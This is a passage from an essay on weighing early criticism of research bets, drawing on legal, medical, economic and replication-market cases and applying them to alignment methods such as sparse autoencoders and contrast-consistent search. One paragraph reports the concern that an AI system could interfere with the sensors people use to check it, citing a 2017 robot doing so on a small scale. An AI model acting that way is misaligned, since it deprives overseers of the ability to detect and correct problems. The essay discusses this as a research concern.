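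In 1977 nobody had shown that the hormone could transmit CJD. Wildy wrote that he and his colleagues suspected the worst but didn't know how bad it was. But Dickinson's warning was specific. He identified a way the treatment could cause harm, and he was writing about the product that patients were receiving. He also knew far more about this kind of disease than specialists in children's growth did. At least one of his suggestions, leaving out the glands of people with dementia, would have let the programme continue. When the MRC finally asked other experts, they took the danger seriously too.

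His letter was private, so it would not count as published dissent, but it is still a useful example of how little proof a warning needs before people should act on it.

### What informed doctors would have done

In his 1996 ruling, Morland accepted that doctors who knew of the risk would not have enrolled new patients after 1 July 1977, but he was not satisfied that they would have stopped treating children already in the programme. The ruling therefore left families without compensation if the patient's treatment had started before that date and continued after it.

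The Court of Appeal overturned this limit in November 1997 (Dyer, 1997, *British families win compensation over CJD deaths*), and the case went back to Morland. At the new hearing, four clinicians from the programme said they would have stopped treating everyone. According to Dyer (1998), in *Families win right to compensation over CJD*, Morland was particularly impressed by an eminent professor at Great Ormond Street children's hospital, whose opinion he thought would have carried enormous weight in 1977. Another professor, Charles Brook, said peer pressure would have prevented any clinician from carrying on alone. Morland now accepted that treatment would have stopped for all patients except those with low blood sugar.

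The health minister explained the resulting rule to Parliament (Hansard, 1998). Patients qualified if at least half their treatment came after 1 July 1977 and used hormone made by certain methods. Five families still received nothing, including that of Alison Lay, who had started treatment in 1972 and was the first person in Britain to die of CJD from the hormone.

The judge measured the warning's credibility by asking what informed doctors would have done if they had heard it. A critic of a research bet could similarly ask whether the people leading the work would have changed course if someone had shown them the objection. The answer is bound to be uncertain. The four clinicians, for example, were describing what they would have done twenty years earlier, and by then they knew that patients had died. The answer can also depend on a few people's reputations, since a warning that one eminent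 professor took seriously might have stopped the whole programme.

### A trial result with two explanations

Vioxx was a painkiller for arthritis that caused fewer stomach problems than older drugs. In March 2000 its maker, Merck, learned the results of the VIGOR trial, which compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen. Patients on Vioxx had five times as many heart attacks. Graeme Peterson, an Australian who began taking Vioxx in May 2001, had a heart attack in December 2003 and sued. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

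In *Merck Sharp & Dohme (Australia) Pty Ltd v Peterson* (2011), appeal judges of the Federal Court of Australia considered what the VIGOR trial had shown. Vioxx might have caused heart attacks, or naproxen might have prevented them, much as aspirin does. The trial could not show which explanation was right because no group took a placebo. Merck preferred the naproxen explanation, and could point to studies of people with other conditions, some of which included a placebo, that had found no similar increase in heart attacks.

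If Vioxx had no effect on the heart, naproxen would have had to prevent 80 per cent of heart attacks to produce a ratio of five. That is a large effect, but the trial included few heart attacks, so the ratio was uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.72 to 14.29. At the bottom of that range, naproxen would have had to prevent only about 42 per cent.

Critics of Vioxx could also name a mechanism. Garret FitzGerald and his co-authors had suggested that the drug might reduce a substance that prevents blood clots without affecting another that promotes them. Merck's scientific advisers recommended investigating this. In a September 2004 paper, however, FitzGerald and others described naproxen's protection combined with chance as a plausible explanation of VIGOR's results, and said there was little evidence in humans that drugs like Vioxx promoted clotting.

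That same month, results from another trial gave much clearer evidence. Among 2,586 patients with a history of bowel polyps, there were 21 heart attacks in the Vioxx group and 9 in the placebo group.

Australia had copied the development risks defence from the 1985 European directive, and the company relied on it against one of Peterson's claims. His lawyers argued that a defect counts as discovered once people know there is a real and serious risk of it. The judges disagreed. In their view, the state of knowledge included both VIGOR's results and the conclusions scientists could draw from them, and those conclusions were uncertain until September 2004. Tesauro's view that a single isolated warning can be enough would have helped Peterson more.

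The company had still received some warning. The trial judge called VIGOR's result a "worrisome and important signal" and thought the company should have told doctors about it by October 2000. The Federal Court of Australia disagreed with him about whether a later change to the drug's official product information was enough, but it also asked whether the company had taken reasonable steps to tell doctors about the signal.

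### Enough evidence for what?

Arbour notes that some commentators were surprised that the trial judge called Vioxx defective because the company gave no warning of the risk, yet also held that nobody could have discovered the risk. But a company can tell doctors about a worrying result before it knows the cause. The growth hormone ruling rests on the same idea, since doctors could have stopped enrolling children because of a suspicion.

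How credible a warning has to be therefore depends on the response the critic thinks it deserved. Suppose a fault would do 100 units of harm, and a careful reader thinks a warning about it has a 10 per cent chance of being right. The expected harm is then 10 units. Under the negligence formula from the drawbridge experiment, this justifies taking a precaution that removes the danger at a burden of 2 units, but not abandoning a project worth 30.

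By this standard, the November 2023 forum post on film reviews was credible enough to justify a similar test on a larger model with a better sparse autoencoder (SAE), but not to justify abandoning SAEs. A critic who says that a team ignored the post should specify whether the team ought to have run that test or abandoned SAEs. The accusation that it failed to run the test is much easier to support, but also less serious.

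Arbour cites Australian legal scholars who point out that a high standard of proof also gives a company a reason not to run the tests that would turn a suspicion into knowledge, although failing to test may itself be negligent. A research team could similarly defend itself indefinitely by dismissing every early negative result as unproven and never trying to reproduce one.

### What peer review adds

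The forum post had no formal peer review. A famous study of genetically modified maize suggests that a team can't safely disregard work for that reason alone, though a backer might argue that it can.

In 2012 Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues published an experiment in the peer-reviewed journal *Food and Chemical Toxicology*. They reported that rats fed a type of modified maize, or given the weedkiller it was designed to tolerate, developed tumours and damage to the liver and kidneys. According to Arbour, critics objected to the use of a tumour-prone strain of rat and said the statistical evidence was inconclusive. The journal retracted the paper in November 2013. Its editors said the results were "not incorrect" but too inconclusive to publish.

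In late 2012, an opponent of genetically modified maize could have cited a peer-reviewed dissenting experiment. Peer review meant that a few referees had thought the paper worth publishing, not that the experiment could support its conclusion. The paper named the strain of rat, so anyone who knew the strain could have seen the problem the day it was published.

Lack of peer review is even weaker evidence about a result's reliability. DeepMind's team announced its negative results on SAEs in a forum post, and other researchers took them seriously because the post described the data, the rival method and the scores in detail. The reader who checked the code behind the 2023 post also did some of a referee's work.

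The weaknesses readers could already see in the maize study in 2012 are better evidence of how credible it was then than its retraction, which came later and shouldn't settle the question.

### Why tests for bad dissent fail

In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), the philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann examined several proposed general tests for identifying dissent that people may ignore, mainly with disputes over climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food in mind. They concluded that none was reliable.

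A rule that disregards critics who act in bad faith, for example because an industry pays them to create doubt, is hard to apply because outsiders can seldom establish a critic's motives. It could also exclude someone who is right despite having bad motives. A rule that admits only critics with relevant expertise is hard to apply because people often disagree about which expertise is relevant. The growth hormone programme treated children, and Dickinson studied a disease of sheep, so a strict expertise rule could have excluded the person who best understood the danger.

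Another possible test of credibility is whether the critic accepts the field's standards of evidence. Almost every critic would pass if those standards are vague, but strict standards would exclude critics who object to the standards themselves, as Casper did in early 2023 when he criticized interpretability research.

The philosopher Helen Longino pays more attention to how a community responds to criticism. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), she argued that a scientific community needs public places for criticism, shared standards, a reasonable equality of intellectual authority among its members, and uptake. Uptake means that members engage with criticism and are willing to change their views in response, though they don't have to agree with it. Critics should also answer replies instead of repeating themselves.

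De Melo-Martín and Intemann doubt that even uptake can identify which dissent is acceptable to ignore. A critic who keeps repeating an objection may be refusing to listen to replies, or may correctly believe that nobody has answered it, and the two sides will usually disagree about which is true.

How people responded to criticism is more useful for judging them, because they may have left a record of what they did. Merck submitted the VIGOR results to the Australian regulator in April 2000, a leading medical journal published them that November, and the company gave reasons for attributing the difference to naproxen. The trial judge later doubted that naproxen could account for the whole difference, but other scientists had been able to examine the results and argue about them. Keeping concerns from the clinicians who could have acted on them, as the officials who ran the growth hormone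 programme did, is much worse than reaching the wrong conclusion.

### Signs that an objection deserved a response

Even if no test can exclude bad dissent, a critic can still show that a particular objection deserved a response. Five features make this easier, although few objections have them all.

An objection is more useful if it gives a mechanism, that is, a reason the method should go wrong, because the team then knows what to look for and can tell whether a new design avoids the problem. Chanin and colleagues explained why the sparsity penalty encourages feature absorption. The November 2023 post offered no mechanism, so readers could blame those particular autoencoders. But a mechanism doesn't prove an objection right, as FitzGerald's own later doubts show.

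**An experiment** shows that the fault occurs, at least in some conditions. It also has to be able to distinguish the critic's explanation from the obvious alternatives, which VIGOR could not do because it had no placebo group. Dickinson's warning deserved action even without an experiment on the hormone, because the possible harm was severe.

The dissenting evidence had to be relevant to the use in question. The judge in the Vioxx case was reluctant to apply the VIGOR study directly to Australian patients, partly because its participants took twice the maximum dose recommended in Australia. Similarly, a result from a model with 70 million parameters may not apply to one a hundred times larger. Relevance also depends on what the backers hoped to achieve, as the dispute over DeepMind's test of SAEs showed.

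A warning is more credible if the critic doesn't gain from the method's failure. It is even more credible if the critic stands to lose, as when OpenAI's researchers reported over-optimisation in a method they were promoting. Warnings also need to be independent of one another, because five posts about the same experiment are evidence of only one result.

The dissent had to name a result that would prove the critic wrong, as Casper's predictions did. A team can then test the objection instead of only arguing about it. It can't do that if the critic would interpret any outcome as confirmation.

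A team can reasonably set aside an objection with none of these features, but one with most of them deserves at least a test or a public reply, even if the team expects it to be wrong.

### A verdict on most of the field

In December 2024, three months before DeepMind's team moved away from SAEs, the alignment researcher John Wentworth published a forum post titled *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What To Do About It*. He claimed that most alignment researchers chose problems that were easy to work on over problems whose solution might save humanity, like the drunk in the old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

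Wentworth described a mechanism by which a field could go wrong. In his example, Alice works on a hard problem, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and leaves, while Bob works on an easy one, produces results and keeps his funding. Over time the field fills up with people like Bob. This is plausible, but Wentworth acknowledged that the mechanism would work in the same way if the easy problems happened to be the right ones. It therefore can't show that a particular method, such as SAEs, was a mistake.

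He did not try to show that in the post. He said he would mostly take his claim about the field as given, because answering every researcher's defence would take hundreds of pages, and he referred readers to arguments elsewhere. A critic who wants to use his dissent against a specific bet should cite those arguments, because a team could have replied to them.

Part of the post is also very hard to refute. Wentworth wrote that people who avoid a hard problem will always find a rationalisation, and will find another if they are argued out of the first. He would therefore see no difference between a researcher with a good reason for working on SAEs and one with an excuse.

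An organiser of a conference that Wentworth had praised replied that blanket dismissals of mainstream work were silly and needlessly antagonised people, and cited SAEs as an exciting line of research. SAEs later produced disappointing results, but Wentworth's post had not specifically warned about them, nor had the organiser's enthusiasm answered any specific objection. Another reader fairly pointed out in Wentworth's defence that he could have good arguments even if he chose not to give them there.

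Wentworth's post does raise one specific difficulty. If an AI system interferes with the sensors people use to check on it, they may be unable to detect a problem and so can't correct it by trial and error. OpenAI's grasping robot had done something similar on a small scale in 2017. A developer could test for such interference or explain how to prevent it, so this objection is much more useful as dissent than the verdict on the field.

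### Contrast-consistent search

If people can't trust what they observe, it would help to find out what the AI system represents as true. In December 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search, doesn't require human-labeled answers or truthful outputs from the model.

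For each yes-or-no question, the method creates one statement that answers yes and one that answers no, then feeds both to the model. A simple probe reads the model's activations and gives each statement a probability of being true, p₊ for the yes version and p₋ for the no version. Training adjusts the probe to make this loss as small as possible, on average, over many questions:

L = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

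The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should when exactly one statement is true. The second penalizes giving both statements a probability of one half. Across six models and ten data sets, the method was on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly.

A year later, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). They proved that truth is not the only thing that satisfies this loss. Take any property that a question either has or lacks, and let h be 1 if it has the property and 0 if it does not. A probe that sets p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h has a loss of

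[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

This is a perfect score, even if the property has nothing to do with the answer.

The proof shows that such a probe would satisfy the loss but leaves open whether training would find one, so the researchers also ran experiments. In one, they added either "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The method often sorted the reviews by the added word instead of by whether they were favourable. In another, they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probe often picked out her opinion. That failure is more relevant to the method's intended use, which is to separate what a model believes from what somebody else believes.

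This dissent has nearly all the features that make an objection credible. Farquhar and colleagues gave a mechanism and demonstrated it, they had not developed the method they criticized, and they proposed checks that a better method could pass. The main doubt is whether the results are relevant, since a distracting word at the end of every prompt is artificial, but the experiment with Alice partly addresses this.

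The paper came too late to count against the decision to develop contrast-consistent search, or against anyone who tried the method during 2023. Some of the doubts had been raised earlier. Burns had discussed the possibility that a model might represent other things that behave like truth, such as what a human would say, and in mid-2023 Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reported that the method could fail on statements containing a negation. But the first team to try the method had no such experiments to consult.

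From 2024 onwards, the paper could have informed any decision to rely on the method as a lie detector or to fund a successor that also learned without labels. Farquhar and colleagues expected successors to have similar trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it was imitating. A team that went ahead without running the paper's checks would have had little excuse.

The paper's implications for SAEs are harder to judge. It appeared four months before another team at the same company published its improved SAE design, and both methods depend on the hope that training without labels will find what the model itself uses. The SAE team therefore had reason to ask whether its own loss singled out the right features, and Bricken and colleagues had already raised a version of that question when they failed to find a satisfactory measure of success. But the proof applies to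 a different loss, so it was a reason to test the SAE method, not evidence that the method would fail.

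## What dissent shows when every method has critics

A backer can accept that an objection was easy to find and came from a credible critic, but still say it proved little because successful methods attract objections too. Copernicus's theory, for example, faced a serious objection for nearly three centuries. If almost every method has critics, an old complaint about a failed method would probably exist even if the method had succeeded.

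Whether this reply works depends on the kind of objection. Methods that succeed may draw some kinds about as often as methods that fail, and other kinds much less often.

### Two invented examples

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here the hypothesis is that a method will fail, and the evidence is an objection that was in print by the adoption date. A reader who learns of the objection should update the odds of failure like this:

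new odds = old odds × P(objection | method fails) / P(objection | method succeeds)

If 95 per cent of methods that fail draw criticism, and so do 90 per cent of those that succeed, then failing methods are only about 1.06 times as likely to draw it (95/90). The existence of a critic is then almost no evidence of failure, and someone who thought a method had a 50 per cent chance of failing should raise that to about 51 per cent on learning that it had one.

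Now suppose the evidence is an experiment in which the method failed at the use its backers intended. If people find such a result for 60 per cent of the methods that fail and 15 per cent of those that succeed, the ratio is 4. Finding one then raises a 50 per cent chance of failure to 80 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance to 50 per cent. Finding none lowers a 50 per cent chance only to 32 per cent, because people find no such result for 40 per cent of the methods that fail.

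Critics of failed bets seldom look for the share of successful methods that also drew critiques, assumed here to be 15 per cent. If the true share were 40 per cent, the ratio would be 1.5 and the chance of failure would rise only to 60 per cent. Studying failed methods can't show which figure is right, so a critic also has to count the critiques of methods that succeeded.

How much the November 2023 forum post on film reviews should have moved a reader's estimate depends on how often good methods lose early comparisons, which nobody can tell from the post itself. If Nanda is right that very good techniques often start out much worse than their rivals, early defeats like this one are common, and the post should have moved the estimate only modestly. If good methods usually win such comparisons from the start, it should have moved the estimate a lot.

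When a developer reports a fault in its own method, as OpenAI did with over-optimisation in 2020, the report shows that the developer knew about the fault. But it may be weak evidence that the method will fail, since careful researchers report faults in good methods too.

Counting critics doesn't help much either, because a popular method attracts more of them simply by having more users.

### Who foresaw the financial crisis

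Economists had a similar argument after 2008, when many officials said that nobody had predicted the financial crisis. Bezemer (2009), in *No One Saw This Coming*, set out to find people who had. He accepted an analyst only if all four of these conditions held:

- The analyst explained how they had reached the conclusion.
- They predicted a recession as well as a fall in property prices, and explained how one would lead to the other.
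- They had made the prediction publicly themselves, so that nobody had to take another person's word for it.
- They attached some timing to it.

Twelve people passed, with warnings dated from 2000 to 2006. The economist Nouriel Roubini, for example, wrote in 2005 that real American house prices would probably fall by at least 30 per cent within three years.

Bezemer's conditions would filter critics of alignment methods well, and most general complaints would fail them. Stephen Casper's ten predictions would do fairly well, since he published them himself and tied them to Anthropic's May 2024 paper. But Bezemer applied the timing condition generously. Kurt Richebächer passed with a 2001 warning that the bubbles would burst "in the foreseeable future", although he also wrote a more definite warning in 2006.

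Bezemer worried about what he called the stopped clock syndrome. With enough commentators guessing, somebody will have predicted whatever happens, and people will repeat the correct guess and forget the others. He answered that lucky guessers should have little theory in common, but the twelve shared an approach. They distinguished financial wealth from real assets such as factories, paid attention to the debt behind the financial wealth, and tracked how money flowed between the two parts of the economy.

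That reasonably answers the suspicion that they guessed at random, but it doesn't address the possibility that their theory predicts crises too often. People whose theory leads them to expect a crash every year will predict every crash, but the theory's likelihood ratio will be exactly 1. The four conditions don't cover an analyst's other predictions. Krugman (2014), in *Why Weren’t Alarm Bells Ringing?*, thought these were the first thing to check, and advised asking anyone who claims to have predicted the crisis how many others they had predicted that never happened.

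Experts can also agree on a false alarm. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *macroeconomics predicted the wrong crisis*, a large group of influential macroeconomists predicted a crisis before 2008, but it never came, and their warnings distracted people from the one that did. Stephen Keen, one of Bezemer's twelve, saw the flaws in the financial system but not what made the 2008 crash so unlike an ordinary one, according to the blog Fabius Maximus (2014). It can be hard to decide whether the fault someone warned about is the one that did the damage.

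Policymakers had said that nobody could reliably identify bubbles or anticipate their effects. In a newspaper article, which the Levy Economics Institute republished as *Why some economists could see the crisis coming*, Bezemer replied that the analysts he had selected had shown it was feasible. His selection supports a weaker claim, that some people who thought this way were right on one very important occasion.

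Some evidence even suggests that a spectacular success is a bad sign. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argued that people who correctly predict an extreme event are likely to be poor forecasters overall, because those who often make extreme predictions are the most likely to get one right. They tested this in two laboratory experiments and on professional economists' forecasts in the *Wall Street Journal*. The forecasts were quarterly predictions of interest rates and inflation over three years, according to Warwick Business School's summary, *those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. The forecasters who had the biggest successes by going against the consensus did worst over the long term.

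However, average accuracy is a harsh standard for someone whose job is to warn. A critic might object to 90 per cent of the methods that fail and 30 per cent of those that succeed. If most methods succeed, she will raise many false alarms and her overall record may look poor. But her objection should triple our estimate of the odds that a method will fail, so it is well worth hearing.

A count of false alarms can also be unfair to the people who raised them. De Scheemaekere, Oosterlinck and Szafarz (2015) pointed out that economists who study crises leave out the ones that somebody averted. If a government acts on a warning and prevents a crisis, the warning can look like a mistake. Likewise, if researchers fix a method because of a critique and the method then succeeds, the critic will seem to have been wrong.

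### How many false alarms were false

Critics of precautionary regulation say it leads governments to act on many dangers that don't exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, tested this by collecting cases that somebody had already described as false alarms. They searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases, most in a few books and articles.

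In the review, a case counted as a genuine false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and scientists later had "high confidence" that the risk was not there. High confidence meant at least 67 per cent, on a scale borrowed from climate science. Only four of the 88 cases met both conditions. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter on the review, that about a third of the 88 were real risks and that the evidence on another third was still uncertain or disputed. The others that did not qualify failed for other reasons, for example because no government had acted.

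One of the four was the American response to swine flu in 1976. After twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill and one died, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people got the vaccine, some of them died as a result, and the epidemic never came. The warning had seemed credible because the virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic and every previous new strain of flu had caused a major epidemic. An objection can therefore be wrong even when it has a mechanism, evidence and expert support.

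Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with dangers that governments ignored. But their 88 cases include only warnings that somebody had dismissed, so the four false alarms among them don't show how often warnings in general turn out to be false. The European Environment Agency's first collection of case studies, published in 2001, was selected the opposite way, since it includes only early warnings that people had wrongly ignored. Neither collection started with a complete list of warnings, so neither can provide a likelihood ratio.

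The definition also leaves out some warnings that were wrong. In 1998 a small study suggested that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella might be linked to autism, but large studies later found no such link. Hansen and Tickner class this as an unregulated alarm because no government withdrew the vaccine. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but anyone who wants to know how much dissent is worth has to count the warning as a mistake.

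Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, made a more basic objection. He thought measuring false alarms was an excellent idea but said that the criteria counted many highly uncertain risks as "real" without any demonstrated harm. To be safe, regulators often assume the worst plausible level of danger, and he accused the researchers of treating such assumptions as true values. In his view, rules like these could explain why the review found so few false alarms, even if there were many. Whoever decides which alignment methods "failed" will face the same accusation, and the dispute over SAEs suggests it will be hard to answer.

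### Forecasting which findings will replicate

Psychologists and economists have avoided some of these problems by asking for people's doubts before anyone knows the result. The organisers of a replication project choose a set of published findings, and forecasters estimate whether each will hold up. Other researchers repeat the experiments, usually with more participants. The forecasters therefore judge the findings that survive as well as those that fail.

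Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, did this for 44 findings from leading psychology journals. They gave each participant $100 to trade contracts that paid $1 if a finding replicated and nothing if it did not, so a contract's price was roughly the group's estimate of the probability of replication. Of the 41 replications finished in time, 16 succeeded. Market prices were on the right side of 50 per cent for 29 of the 41 (71 per cent). In a survey before trading began, the participants' average estimates were right for 23 of 40 findings, which is not clearly better than chance.

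Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated the exercise with 21 experiments. According to Times Higher Education's *Betting scientists correctly predict reproducibility of papers*, the market's 206 traders collectively predicted 18 of the 21 outcomes correctly.

Laypeople can also predict some replication results. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2019), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social Science Studies Replicate*, gave short descriptions of 27 findings to 233 people without a doctorate in psychology. The published version, *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, reports that their accuracy was 59 per cent, and 67 per cent among those who were also told how strong the original evidence was. The lower figure is only slightly better than always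 predicting success, which would have been right 52 per cent of the time because 14 of the 27 findings replicated. But when most of the group agreed, it was usually right. Nine of the ten findings it trusted most replicated, and none of the four it doubted most did. The group was divided over the other 13, of which 5 replicated.

Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled the two market studies with two others, for a total of 103 findings. About half replicated. Traders collectively doubted 31 findings, of which only 3 replicated. They had therefore doubted beforehand roughly 54 per cent of the findings that failed and 6 per cent of those that replicated, a likelihood ratio of about 9. Such doubt would raise a 50 per cent chance of failure to about 90 per cent.

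The traders' confidence was less useful, since about a third of the findings they collectively expected to replicate did not. They were too optimistic overall, with an average price of 63 cents when 49 per cent of the findings replicated. Gordon and colleagues caution that some of the failures may have been false negatives, because two of the projects had limited statistical power.

These results show that doubt at the time can be very informative, but not that published dissent is. The organisers asked for an opinion on every finding, while critics who publish choose their own targets and often ignore methods they have no quarrel with. Traders lost money if they doubted everything, and few critics face a similar penalty. A market price also combines many people's opinions, including those of people who would never have written a critique, whereas a single forum post is more like one trader's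 opinion.

It is also unclear how much the traders added to the information in the published results. Replication Index's *Prediction Markets of Replicability* (2021) points out that a rule of trusting only findings with a p-value below 0.00006, meaning extremely strong statistical evidence, would have been right about 28 of the 41 replications in the first study, one fewer than the market. Gordon and colleagues found a similar pattern with a less strict threshold. Findings with p-values of 0.005 or less replicated about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the others.

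If a simple rule can identify weak evidence as well as a market can, a team may not need critics to see that its own evidence is weak. The lack of a warning from critics is then a weaker excuse, but a warning would also have added less.

Nobody should apply a ratio of 9 directly to alignment research. A replication produces a result within months, judged by a rule the organisers set beforehand, whereas experts still disagree about whether SAEs have failed. The forecasts also concern experiments on people. *A metric of knowledge as information compression reflects reproducibility predictions*, a study of biomedical research, notes that the features associated with successful replication in the social sciences explain only a modest part of the variation and may not apply to other fields.

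### A fair audit of an alignment bet

The same approach could show how much weight to give early criticism of alignment methods. It would take more work than searching for old warnings, and most of that work would be on methods that nobody is complaining about.

The auditors should first choose the methods by a rule that doesn't depend on how the methods turned out, such as taking every alignment method that at least two large laboratories adopted between 2017 and 2023. Camerer and colleagues are a good model. They included every experiment that met their rules on journal, date, design, participants, equipment and results, even those that somebody had already tried to replicate, because leaving those out could have made the sample unrepresentative. They also explained the one case in which they departed from their rule for choosing a study within a paper.

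The auditors should then fix an adoption date for each method, and separate dates for later expansions, before anyone looks for critiques. The search has to be equally thorough for every method. They could search the same conferences, preprint servers and forums for each method's name, using archived pages where possible, and keep everything published by the adoption date. They shouldn't search for the fault that later became famous, because a method that succeeded has no such fault, and the failures would look better criticised than they were.

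People who don't know the outcome should grade the critiques the search finds, recording which signs of credibility each one had, such as a mechanism or an experiment on the intended use. Qualified raters of this kind will be hard to find. The auditors could recruit statisticians or researchers from neighbouring fields and remove names and dates from the critiques. Some raters would still recognise the method, so the auditors should ask each rater to guess the outcome afterwards. If the raters guess well, readers should trust the grades less.

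A separate panel should decide which methods held up, using standards written in advance and without seeing the grades. It needs a category for unsettled cases, as Hansen and colleagues had, and should publish the results twice, counting those cases first as methods that held up and then as methods that didn't. It should also note when developers changed a method because of a critique, since the critique may have been correct even though the method succeeded.

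The auditors can then work out a likelihood ratio for each grade of critique, though they shouldn't expect it to be precise. Suppose they study ten methods that failed and ten that held up, and find that critics had demonstrated a failure on the intended use for six of the methods that failed and two of those that held up. The ratio is 3, but if those eight critiques had been scattered at random among the twenty methods, a gap at least that large in the same direction would appear about 8 per cent of the time. Alignment may not have produced enough settled methods for a much larger sample. Adding methods from the rest of machine learning would help, but critics may behave differently in some of those fields.

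Parts of this already exist for SAEs and RLHF. Readers could score Casper's predictions by a fixed rule, but he was one forecaster assessing one paper. The 2023 survey of RLHF's problems covered a single method and was not meant to test whether earlier critics had been right. Kantamneni and colleagues looked back for negative results on SAEs, but they didn't do the same for a method that had held up. None of these sources gives the second number in the likelihood ratio. Anyone who says that dissent "should have" changed a decision about SAEs or RLHF is therefore estimating that number from experience, and ought to state the estimate.

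### What a team can do about constant criticism

A team can't wait for such an audit, and it can't answer every critic. It can start by grouping objections that rest on the same evidence. For each group, it can then ask which test would take the least work and whether any result would change the plan.

The table shows how an SAE team might have done this at the start of 2024. The objections come from work that was public by then, but the tests and the estimates of effort are illustrative guesses.

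| Objection | Cheapest useful test | Effort | Result that would change the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse features make worse classifiers than raw activations | Repeat the film-review comparison on a larger model with a better autoencoder | Days | Clear losses on several tasks |
| People may find a feature convincing even if training has taught it nothing | Compare the trained dictionary with a random one | One or two weeks | Similar scores for both |
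| Training may miss the features the model really uses | Train on artificial data with known features | A few weeks | Most of the features missing |
| There may be no single correct list of features | Many experiments with different dictionaries | Months | Hard to say in advance |

The team should run the tests near the top, because they take little time and a bad result would matter. A test that takes one person a week and has a 10 per cent chance of correctly stopping a 100-week project early would save about ten weeks on average. This holds only if the team would stop after a bad result. If it would explain away any result, the test is not decisive and the team might as well skip it.

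The last objection in the table is important, but it would take a lot of work to test, and no single result would settle it. The team could reasonably set it aside if it only wants to watch for a few particular features, but not if it hopes to list every feature in the model.

Ranking objections by the effort needed to test them goes wrong when an objection takes a lot of effort to test and the possible harm is severe. A team then needs a precaution it can take without settling the question, such as delaying a release or keeping another safeguard in place. One member of the committee that advised on swine flu in 1976 suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The committee's minutes show no real discussion of the idea, and the officials who talked about it during a break thought distribution would take too long. They may have been right, but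 the committee should have debated this middle course on the record.

Doubts inside the team are worth collecting too, since the replication markets worked by asking people who might otherwise have said nothing. Before a test, a manager could ask everyone for an anonymous probability that the method will pass. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, used a market among 162 social scientists to help choose which of 41 experiments to replicate. A laboratory could choose its tests similarly, and would gradually learn whose doubts to take seriously.

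For every objection it doesn't test, the team should write down the date, the reason and what would make it reconsider. Two sentences are enough: "We set this aside in January 2024 because the models were tiny and one layer had almost no active features. We will reopen it if anyone gets the same result on a model above two billion parameters." With this on record, neither the team nor its critics can later claim that the team overlooked the objection, though they can still argue about whether the reason was good.

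Teams have an incentive to write such notes only after a method has failed, or to publish them only when the notes make them look wise. The notes are most useful if teams keep them from the start and also publish them for methods that worked, because hardly anyone goes back to look for critics of those methods.
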